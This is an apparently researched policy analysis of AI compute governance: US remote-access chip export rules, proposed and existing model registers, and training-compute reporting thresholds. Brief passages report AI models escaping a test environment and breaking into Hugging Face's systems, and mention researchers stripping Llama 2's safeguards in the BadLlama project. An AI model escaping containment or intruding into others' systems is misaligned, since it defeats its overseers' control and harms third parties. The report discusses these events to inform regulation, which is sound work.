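Commerce filed its remote-access rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (The US government has officially called AI "Super Intelligence" since September 2026.) Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

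The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier has "knowledge" that a data centre, in any country, will use them to provide a significant volume of compute to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China and, with it, Hong Kong. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by not asking how the chips will be used. Export law usually exempts foreign-made products that contain only a little American technology, but Morrison Foerster point out that this exemption does not apply here.

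A data centre can also come under the rule long after it bought its chips. If it starts to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence, even if that party had no role in the original sale. The licence applies to the chips and to changes in their use, which keeps the rule closer to the bureau's traditional power over goods than a rule on remote access itself would be. The effect is similar, however, and a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the old position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it.

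Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". For a company that has to buy new chips every few years, losing its supply could hurt more than a fine. The rule also makes claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. The bureau will review applications case by case, and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

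**How many chips the threshold allows.** The volume counts as significant above 12 million aggregate TPP, meaning the TPP of all the chips added together. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, because halving the length doubles the speed. TPP therefore avoids the uncertainty about number formats that affects estimates based on a bill. For Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP each, the limit is only about 330 chips.

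This threshold is low by the standards of frontier training. The top speed of 760 H100s is about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second, less than a hundredth of the speed at which Biden's order required a cluster report. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, a little over a year for 10^25, and about four days for 10^23, which is more than AlphaFold 2 needed. The threshold covers work well below the frontier, including specialised scientific models and commercial services that only run finished models. The rule's preamble lists both training and running advanced models as concerns.

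The threshold is a speed, so the length of time a customer uses the chips doesn't count. A customer can use 700 H100s for years without bringing its provider under the rule, but having 800 would make the rule apply immediately.

**Linked data centres.** The count covers a single data centre or a group of linked ones, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator cannot avoid the rule by putting 400 chips in each of two connected buildings. But if a customer rents 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies, no single provider passes the threshold. Counting those chips together would require the shared records that Egan and Heim proposed. Splitting the chips this way would make it harder to train one large model, but not to train several small models or run finished ones.

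The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each person. The bureau considers them a smaller threat to national security. But the exemption depends on the purpose of the computation, which is harder for a provider to verify than the amount. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, builds both recommenders and large language models. A provider serving such a company would have to either trust its description of the work or inspect the work more closely than most cloud contracts allow.

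Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to five more countries where the bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion": Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the US are exempt if reports are filed. Stan describes the reports as monthly, and Morrison Foerster says the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips must file them.

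Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must also investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. This is the closest the US has come to a binding know-your-customer duty for compute providers, although its purpose is only to find customers with Chinese owners or controllers. The Commerce Department will consider import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls for countries that tolerate evasion, which raises the question of how far US law should reach abroad.

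### Early effects

The first deadline for existing services is still more than two months away, but the rule has already changed what companies do. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly warned buyers in the region that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Some operators that took on Chinese customers are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia hardware, and lenders have frozen financing for such projects. If these reports are right, the threat of losing future supply has made companies act before the bureau has penalised anyone.

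Estimates of the money involved come almost entirely from SemiAnalysis, which sells data on chip supply. AIAIAI.FYI cites only SemiAnalysis for its figure of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Nanos and colleagues themselves give a figure of at least about $11 billion for 2026, taken from public trade statistics. Those statistics record the value of goods crossing borders, not the number of cancelled cloud contracts, so the two figures do not confirm each other.

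SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. The estimate first appeared in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) a week before the rule took effect, so it describes earlier smuggling. It comes from SemiAnalysis's own model of where each chip goes. In support, Nanos and colleagues note that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending.

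Part of that gap comes from how the two countries record trade. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears in only one of the two accounts. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. Prices are better evidence: goods on the Indonesian and Malaysian routes averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit in 2026, far more than an ordinary server costs. This makes a substantial trade in AI servers likely, but it doesn't establish the 1.5-gigawatt figure.

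If that figure is roughly right, the November rule can have only a limited effect. The rule affects data centres that want to keep buying American chips lawfully. Chips already smuggled into China are held by people who have broken a stricter rule, and no overseas provider can disconnect them.

### Information or denial

American officials present the rule mainly as a way to deny chips to a rival. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would help protect America's lead in the AI race. The rule's preamble is more specific, warning that Chinese access to rented compute could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

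What regulators learn depends on how providers comply. An operator that applies for a licence must tell the bureau about its Chinese customers and the compute they use, but if it drops those customers instead, it doesn't need a licence and the bureau learns only that they have gone. The reports on halted shipments and unwanted chips suggest that many firms are choosing to withdraw. The only information the bureau will receive either way is the monthly reports on exempt American companies, which cover chip shipments but not how the chips are used.

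| Measure | What the government would learn | Whose access it limits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Location and power of very large clusters; details of the largest training runs | Nobody's | Revoked January 2025 |
| Customer-identification proposal (2024) | Some training runs by foreign customers, whose identities providers would hold | Foreign customers who fail the checks | Not final by January 2025 |
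| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Chip volumes by country and by approved operator | Bottom-tier countries; middle-tier buyers beyond their quota | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
| January 2026 chip rule | Buyers' customer checks and, for some sales, their remote users | Chinese buyers refused a licence | Took effect January 2026 |
| November 2026 rule | Large Chinese customers, if their provider applies; chip shipments to US companies in five countries | Chinese companies whose provider has no licence; unlicensed buyers in five countries | In effect; comments open |

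Regulators would not learn of a training run by an American or European developer through any of the surviving measures. They would have under Executive Order 14110, which the US has not replaced with another rule on compute providers.

Patel and colleagues argue that the old arrangement served American interests better even where Chinese developers were concerned, because the US could monitor Chinese labs that rented chips abroad and cut them off almost instantly. They are right that the US could cut the labs off, but it had an opportunity to monitor them more than an established practice of doing so. A data centre in Malaysia had no general duty to tell Washington who its customers were, and the Megaspeed affair suggests that American officials were still trying to work out where many of the chips had gone. Patel and colleagues also count the profits of American chip companies as a benefit,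 and SemiAnalysis covers that industry.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), written nine months before the rule, described limits on remote access as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use compute over time. The November rule could still develop in that direction. Because the bureau decides each application on its merits, it could grant licences on condition that the provider keeps usage records and reports large training runs. The US would then have information and the power to cut a customer off. If the bureau refuses nearly every application, Chinese developers will have more reason to rely on chips at home. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks they may move training to China and keep inference overseas. Training, the activity regulators most want to know about, would then happen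 where they can see least of it. The rule also covers inference, so the overseas work would still need licences wherever a provider passed the threshold.

Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can also lawfully build data centres in the US and use them from abroad. Export rules don't cover the chips in these data centres because they never leave the country. The 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to identify Chinese customers who rented from them, but it would not have applied to a Chinese company that owned its data centre.

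### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its duties for general-purpose models on the developers. They must tell the European Commission when a model passes 10^25 operations of training compute, but the company that rented them the chips does not have to report the run. A regulator could ask the provider for its records in an investigation, but it gets no routine report to compare with the developer's. EU energy law applies to data centres directly and requires operators with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for roughly 400 H100s, to report their energy use every year. Officials can learn from these reports that a large site exists, but an annual total is far too coarse to show training.

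The UK's 2018 network-security regulations require cloud companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents, which corresponds to the role Heim and colleagues call "securer". The regulations do not require these companies to identify customers who buy large amounts of compute.

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, comes closer to know-your-customer (KYC) rules. It requires companies to verify users' real identities before providing services such as internet access, domain registration and messaging. These checks make people traceable online, and they apply equally to someone registering one web address and a company preparing a frontier training run.

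## What would a government register of AI models contain, and what do existing ones show?

A compute provider's records can show that a customer used many chips, but not what the customer made with them. A government has to ask the developer for that information, and a register makes such requests routine. McKernon and colleagues have worked out a detailed design for such a register, with one central database of frontier models in each country. Existing schemes look quite different. China lists more than a thousand AI services, the EU has delayed the start of its database until the end of 2027, and American states mostly tell developers to publish documents themselves.

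### What a developer would file

McKernon and colleagues give four purposes for a register. Officials would know which frontier models exist and roughly what each can do. They could also tell which models a rule applies to and whom to contact or sue. Legislators could build later laws on the register's categories, for example by requiring stronger security above a certain level of ability. Finally, civil servants would learn how models work by running the register, so McKernon and colleagues propose keeping that work inside government. As a warning against outsourcing, they cite Boeing, which carried out part of its own safety certification before a string of failures.

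The register would not license models. A developer could report that its model gives dangerous help with biological weapons and still release it, unless a separate law prevented the release. McKernon and colleagues accept this because they consider safety tests and security standards for AI too immature to enforce. Developers would have to report the results of any tests they ran, but the register would not require any.

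Here is an entry for an invented model, Heron 2, from an invented company, Larkfield AI, using the recommended fields. Parameters are another name for weights. Some models use only part of the network to process each token, so the entry gives both the total number of parameters and the number active for each token.

| Field | Entry for Heron 2 |
|---|---|
| Developer | Larkfield AI Ltd; company number, registered address, emergency telephone number |
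| Model and status | Heron family, version 2.0; release planned for 3 March |
| Openness | Weights, training data and code all private |
| Size | 1.5 trillion parameters, of which 250 billion are active on average |
| Training compute | 1.5 × 10^26 operations: 1.2 × 10^26 in the main run, 0.3 × 10^26 in later training |
| Training data | 80 trillion tokens; text, labelled images of people, recordings of voices |
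| Architecture | Transformer with 96 layers; accepts text, images and sound; can search an outside document store |
| Hardware | Cluster with a top speed of 10^20 operations a second, rented from a named cloud company |
| Security | Encrypted weights; two employees must approve any copy |
| Evaluations | Tests of cyberattack and biology skills, with scores; hired attackers got past the safeguards in 14 of 400 attempts |
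| Functions | Answers questions and writes software; testers found it could also plan laboratory work |
| Monitoring after release | Staff track blocked requests, investigate above a set rate and report serious cases to the authorities |

An official can check some of these figures against one another. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token, counting both the forward and the backward step. For Heron 2 that gives:

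6 × 250 billion × 80 trillion = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

This matches the figure for the main run. The check would catch a careless entry, but a dishonest developer could understate all three numbers together, and the official would then need the cloud company's records to detect this.

The proposal leaves out details that would be more useful to thieves or competitors than to officials. Developers would not have to disclose the sources or copyright status of their data, the precise architecture, or the location of data centres. Government records can be stolen too, as in 2015, when a breach at the US government's personnel office exposed 22.1 million records.

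### Who reads it, and when

Almost everything in the entry would be confidential. Anyone could search for Heron 2 and find its number and the company that registered it, Larkfield AI. The company could also display an official symbol, backed by a digital certificate. American drug registers are more open, since patients can look up a medicine's approval status and find cheaper equivalents, although trial data stay private. McKernon and colleagues argue that a closed register would raise fewer legal questions and meet less resistance from developers, so a government could set it up sooner. That is a good reason to start with a closed register, but a weaker one for keeping test results confidential permanently, because outside researchers cannot point out flaws in a test they cannot see.

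Developers would register a model before giving the public any access to it, directly or through a programming interface. Other industries register earlier. In the US, companies register new drugs before clinical trials begin and pesticides before manufacture, and nuclear plants go through review from the design phase. McKernon and colleagues decided against earlier registration for AI because developers don't yet know during training what a model can do, and many models never reach the public. They conceded that a model could cause harm before release if developers lost control of it during testing or someone stole its weights.

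The first of those has since happened. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A register that developers fill in at release would have had no entry for models still in testing. Developers could close much of this gap by filing a short notice when they start a large training run, giving a contact, the planned compute and the site, and could leave the full entry until release.

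McKernon and colleagues propose to make developers comply mainly by requiring customers to use only registered models. American pharmacies have a similar duty to verify that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner, and employers can face penalties for knowingly hiring people who are not authorized to work in the country. A business that used an unregistered model would be fined in proportion to its turnover and the extent of its use. The duty could start six to twelve months after the register opened, to give customers time to learn about it.

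Developers that failed to register would pay a percentage of annual turnover or a daily fine. To support the percentage, the proposal cites Pfizer, which paid $2.3 billion, or 4.6 per cent of its turnover, in 2009 for promoting drugs for unapproved uses, and Volkswagen, which paid $4.3 billion for using software to cheat on emissions tests. Neither company was penalised for failing to register. The UK's register of overseas entities is a closer precedent, with a daily penalty until the owner files, but a fixed sum that would worry a university laboratory would be trivial for Google.

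Some of the registers that the 2024 design for AI draws on also have inspectors. In the US Select Agent programme, which covers dangerous germs and toxins, officials inspect laboratories to verify their filings and run background checks on key staff. The AI design has no equivalent inspections or background checks.

### When does a new version need a new entry?

Developers usually keep changing a model after they release it. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI announced it in 2020, the largest 1,400 times the size of the smallest, and by 2024 the name covered at least fifty models. Requiring a full entry for every change would overwhelm developers and officials with paperwork, but without any new entries the register would soon describe models that nobody used any more.

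McKernon and colleagues base their proposal for related models on drug registration, where a company can put several strengths of a medicine in one entry if the active ingredient is the same. A developer would register a family of models, described by its most capable members. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's best by, for example, 20 per cent in size, training compute, amount of data or score on a test of a dangerous ability. Otherwise, the developer would file only its name.

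Suppose Larkfield trains Heron 2 for another 0.1 × 10^26 operations and releases the result as Heron 2.1. This brings the total to 1.6 × 10^26, a rise of 7 per cent, so Larkfield files only a name, not a full entry. But the proposal compares each version with the best one so far, so a developer could double its training compute through four increases of 19 per cent (1.19^4 ≈ 2.0) without filing a full entry. A regulator could prevent this by measuring each increase from the last full entry instead.

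The margins of error loosen the rule further. The proposal allows compute figures to be wrong by up to 10 per cent. If Larkfield overstated the first model's compute by 10 per cent and understated the second's by 10 per cent, the true figure could rise by 47 per cent before the reported one rose by 20. For training data, where the margin is 5 per cent, the true figure could rise by 33 per cent before the reported one rose by 20. Measuring every version the same way would remove most of this discrepancy.

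**Fine-tuning** usually takes far too little compute to reach the 20 per cent line, but it can still change a model a great deal. Further training of this kind turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT. A small amount of training on software flaws might make Heron 2 much better at breaking into computers. The limit on dangerous abilities is meant to catch such cases, but McKernon and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that there were not yet reliable tests to apply it.

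If Heron 2 were an open-weight model, anyone could fine-tune it too. Read literally, the proposal would require everyone who did so to register, because each resulting model's total training compute would exceed 10^26 operations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines avoid this by treating someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute. For Heron 2, that would be 0.5 × 10^26 operations, far more than a hobbyist could afford. This rule would also exempt anyone who cheaply trained away the model's safeguards, as researchers did with Meta's Llama 2 in a project called BadLlama.

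Developers can also merge models, for example by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned versions of the same original. Suppose a company merges a version of Heron 2 that is good at chemistry with another that is good at planning long tasks. Adding the two versions' compute totals gives about 3 × 10^26 operations, but that counts the original training run twice. Counting only the merge gives almost zero, because merging takes very little compute. The 2024 proposal has no rule for merges, and a rule based on a percentage of compute could not cover them.

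For both fine-tunes and merges, a better test would be whether the evaluation results in the old entry still hold. The developer would have to rerun the evaluations to find out, which takes time but much less compute than training a new model. The entry should also name the models a version descends from, so that officials who learn of a flaw in one model can find related models.

Some important changes don't alter a model's weights. For example, a developer might relax its security or open an old model to many more customers. To catch such changes, McKernon and colleagues would have developers confirm or correct every entry twice a year. They thought quarterly reports, which the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, were too burdensome and annual ones would go out of date.

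The proposed rules also discourage developers from putting unrelated models in one family to save work. If one version needs stronger security because of its capabilities, the whole family needs it, so developers have a reason to keep families small. The time limits need minor revision. A model released more than two years after the first registration would start a new family, so the separate requirement for a full entry after three years would never apply.

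### China's filings

China has the longest list, which it keeps mainly to manage the effect of AI on public opinion. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can sway public opinion or mobilise people have had to file those algorithms and assess their security, according to 解, 任 and 周 (2026) in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview by the law firm Han Kun. Since January 2023, companies have had to make a similar filing for software that generates text, voices or images. Chatbots and similar products must also be filed as generative AI services, a combination that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. An app that only calls a model someone else has filed needs a simpler registration with the local internet regulator.

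By 31 October 2026 companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 apps, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办), the national internet regulator. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies filed 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 they filed in all of 2025. Filings sped up during the year, from 48 in January and February, which brought the total to the 796 given in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, to 133 in September and October.

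The public list gives each service's name, company, region and filing number. It has no figures for size, compute or test results, and the regulator does not publish companies' assessments of their own security. Apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use, either prominently or on their product page. This is close to the public identifier that McKernon and colleagues want, and it lets a user trace an app to the company responsible for its model.

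This is formally only a filing, but a company may not launch a public service of this kind without completing it, so it works much like a licence. Under a Chinese technical standard from 2024, providers must sample at least 1,000 of a model's answers, and 90 per cent must pass. Most of the standard is about forbidden content, from political subversion to discrimination, so a service that is good at finding software flaws could still pass easily.

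The list gives little information about model versions. The notice for September and October records a change to only one of more than a thousand existing entries. Chinese developers update their models far more often than that, so either most updates don't count as changes or companies don't report them. In November Apple completed a filing to extend its AI service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried with 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The filing seems to be tied to the service and the devices it runs on, and a reader who looks up a filing number can't tell which model weights the service currently uses.

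China also has fewer registered apps than filed services, which is odd because any small company can build an app on someone else's model. The true number of such apps must be far higher than 955. Many would not need to register because they have no influence on public opinion. Others have probably failed to register, and the published totals don't show how many apps are in each group.

### The European database and the notification duty

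The EU's AI Act created two separate duties. The first is to register high-risk systems, meaning AI for sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, in a database. Providers must register themselves and each system before putting it on the market, according to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 49 Registration* (2024). The database lists uses of AI rather than models, so if one company used Heron 2 to rank job applicants and another used it to write advertisements, only the first use would appear.

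The public will be able to read most entries, except those on policing, migration and border control, which go into a restricted section. Providers must also register systems that fall in one of the sensitive categories but that they have decided pose no significant risk. These entries may be the most useful to outsiders, because they show where a company has exempted itself. The European Commission proposed abolishing this requirement in 2025. Legislators kept it but shortened the form in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Providers no longer have to summarise why they think the exemption applies or list the countries where they sell the system. Readers will see which exemption the company invoked but not its reasoning, though national authorities can ask for the full assessment.

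Nobody has to use the database yet, because the rules that define these high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027. The Omnibus postponed them from August 2026. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, follow on 2 August 2028, but those systems do not have to be registered. One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline of the law, *AI Act* (2025). The standards bodies published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

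The second duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of these models, but the technical documents stay confidential. This is the closest Europe has to the register McKernon and colleagues proposed.

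The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines, as 高 reported. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported that the requests dealt with systemic risk and went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (*欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*, 2026). The Commission did not publish the full list of recipients.

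The same article points to a gap in the Act, whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. The Act also defines a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market. A developer that trains a very capable model and keeps it in the laboratory can therefore argue that it has nothing to notify. The two-week rule suggests otherwise, since a developer can know before training ends that its model will pass the threshold. However, the rule helps much less with a model the developer means to keep for its own use than with one it plans to sell.

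### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no register. The largest frontier developers must publish a document explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an old one, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can black out trade secrets. Anyone can read these reports, which contain much more than the name and number that consumers would find in McKernon and colleagues' register. But each company publishes its reports on its own website in its own format, and readers have to know which companies to look for.

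Some information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The largest developers also send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries cover unreleased models, which the EU's database and the 2024 proposal leave out. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

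SB 53 adds the compute from retraining to a model's total, as 虎嗅网 notes, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. The law does not define "substantially modified", and the developer first decides whether an update needs a new report.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety documents but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Under amendments passed in 2026, the largest developers must register themselves, but not their models, with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services by filing a statement that identifies them and their owners.

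The Trump administration has tried to displace such laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft legislation overriding them. Only an act of Congress or a court ruling can cancel a state law, so the order could not do so itself. In September 2026 虎嗅网 still treated SB 53 as one of the laws developers faced, and described an Illinois act whose triggers include developing a model. The federal measures of 2026 are voluntary and do not replace the state laws with binding rules.

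### Voluntary previews in Washington

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, offers the government access to the model itself, which no register does. National security agencies are building a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability, and a model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before they release the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. These details come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

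Two months later the administration finished the voluntary framework that puts the order into practice. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details of the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In October the public still had no definition of a covered frontier model or criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a given model should have gone through the process or whether it passed.

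The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already do classified work for the government, carry out the assessments and leave the final decision to the agencies. These centres take no money from AI developers, but they depend for much of their work on the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency. They would therefore be a better check on the developers than on the agency.

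On 29 September the heads of the main AI companies signed a further agreement with Trump at the White House. They agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether AI systems do what their designers intended, and to try to keep their systems from hacking into others, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump posted the text online and said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety, but did not name any members. The auditors could provide better evidence than a developer's own account, depending on who picks them and who can read their findings.

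### Does anyone check the filings, or use them?

| Scheme | What the developer provides | What outsiders can read | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKernon and colleagues' proposal | A full entry before release | Whether a model is registered | Officials, mostly on paper |
| China's generative AI filings | A filing and a security assessment | Service, company and filing number | The regulator, before launch |
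| EU database, from December 2027 | An entry for each sensitive use | Most entries | National authorities |
| EU notification | A notice and technical documents | A list of models | The AI Office, which can test a model |
| California's SB 53 | Published reports; confidential incident reports | The reports, with trade secrets removed | The attorney general, after the fact |
| Executive Order 14409 | Access to the model, voluntarily | Nothing about individual models | Security agencies |

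China is the only place where a regulator routinely examines a filing before the public can use the service, and the review mainly covers the service's output. In Europe and California, officials start from the developer's account and check it if they have a reason to. The AI Office's power to test models is potentially the strongest check in the table, but it is only four months old.

The clearest use of these records so far is to identify whom to contact, which has some value, especially when many of the companies are abroad. The AI Office could write to more than 30 providers within weeks of gaining its powers, and in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

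A register does not alert officials promptly when something goes wrong. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a company blog post". A register entry describes a model on the day the developer files the entry, and even corrections twice a year would not have told officials about the break-in sooner. McKernon and colleagues would keep incident reports in a separate database that officials could link to the register. California already requires such reports within days, and New York will do so from January 2027. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who may know about a problem before their employer files anything.

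## Which trigger should decide who must report?

Every register or customer check needs a reporting trigger, the test that decides whether a model, company or computing cluster falls under the rule. The early AI laws mostly used training compute. By December 2026 that choice looked weaker, because developers had built some of the best models with less compute than lawmakers had assumed they would need.

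### Why legislators chose training compute

A developer has to reserve chips before it trains a model, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will take. A regulator can therefore require notice before the model exists, when nobody can yet test what it can do. A compute trigger also leaves out small companies. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 69 million hours on one H100 chip, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

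There is little scientific basis for setting the threshold at exactly 10^26 operations. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that no research shows that models trained with more compute than this are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, defended the number as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4. Critics replied that the threshold would cover more and more models as compute got cheaper, and legislators added a second condition, that the training compute had cost at least $100 million.

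In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations gets the "systemic risk" label by default. Its developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model does not deserve the label, and the Commission can apply the label to a model below the threshold.

California's SB 53 requires any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations to report on releases and incidents. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the company and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Executive Order 14110 also used 10^26, but only to require companies to provide information. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a specialised model could be dangerous at a much smaller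 scale.

### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). AI companies usually keep such figures secret, and outside estimates had typically been too high. The figures include the training that follows the main run, according to a clarification by Anthropic reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to that post pointed out that the largest Claude models could still have exceeded 10^26, because Kaplan's statement covered only "most" models.

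SB 53 therefore did not require Anthropic to publish reports on most of the models it released that year, though it could do so voluntarily. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying only on the training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had also left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI, whose models carried out the break-in, had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the incident.

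Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently. Anthropic's draft federal bill uses the same number. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would eventually cover start-ups far from the frontier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he also said the threshold is about a hundredth of what leading models use.

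Kaplan's figures, published four days after that remark, show that most of the year's Claude models used less than ten times the proposed threshold, so the comparison is wrong for them. Sacks has a better case on start-ups, because a well-funded one can afford the roughly $14 million that 10^25 operations cost at $2 per chip-hour. California's legislators may soon have to settle the question. AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December, would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 operations, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*.

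### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Three years before the first thresholds, OpenAI researchers measured how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute a task needs. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 image-recognition program fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

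Recent estimates for language models are much higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, is an average from comparisons of different-sized models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where the algorithms and data were the same. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

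At that rate, a capability that requires 10^26 operations today will require about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The requirement will drop below the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (lowest estimate by Ho and colleagues) | 10^26 | 10^26 | Never |
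| 1.7-fold (Hernandez and Brown, image recognition) | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4.3 years |
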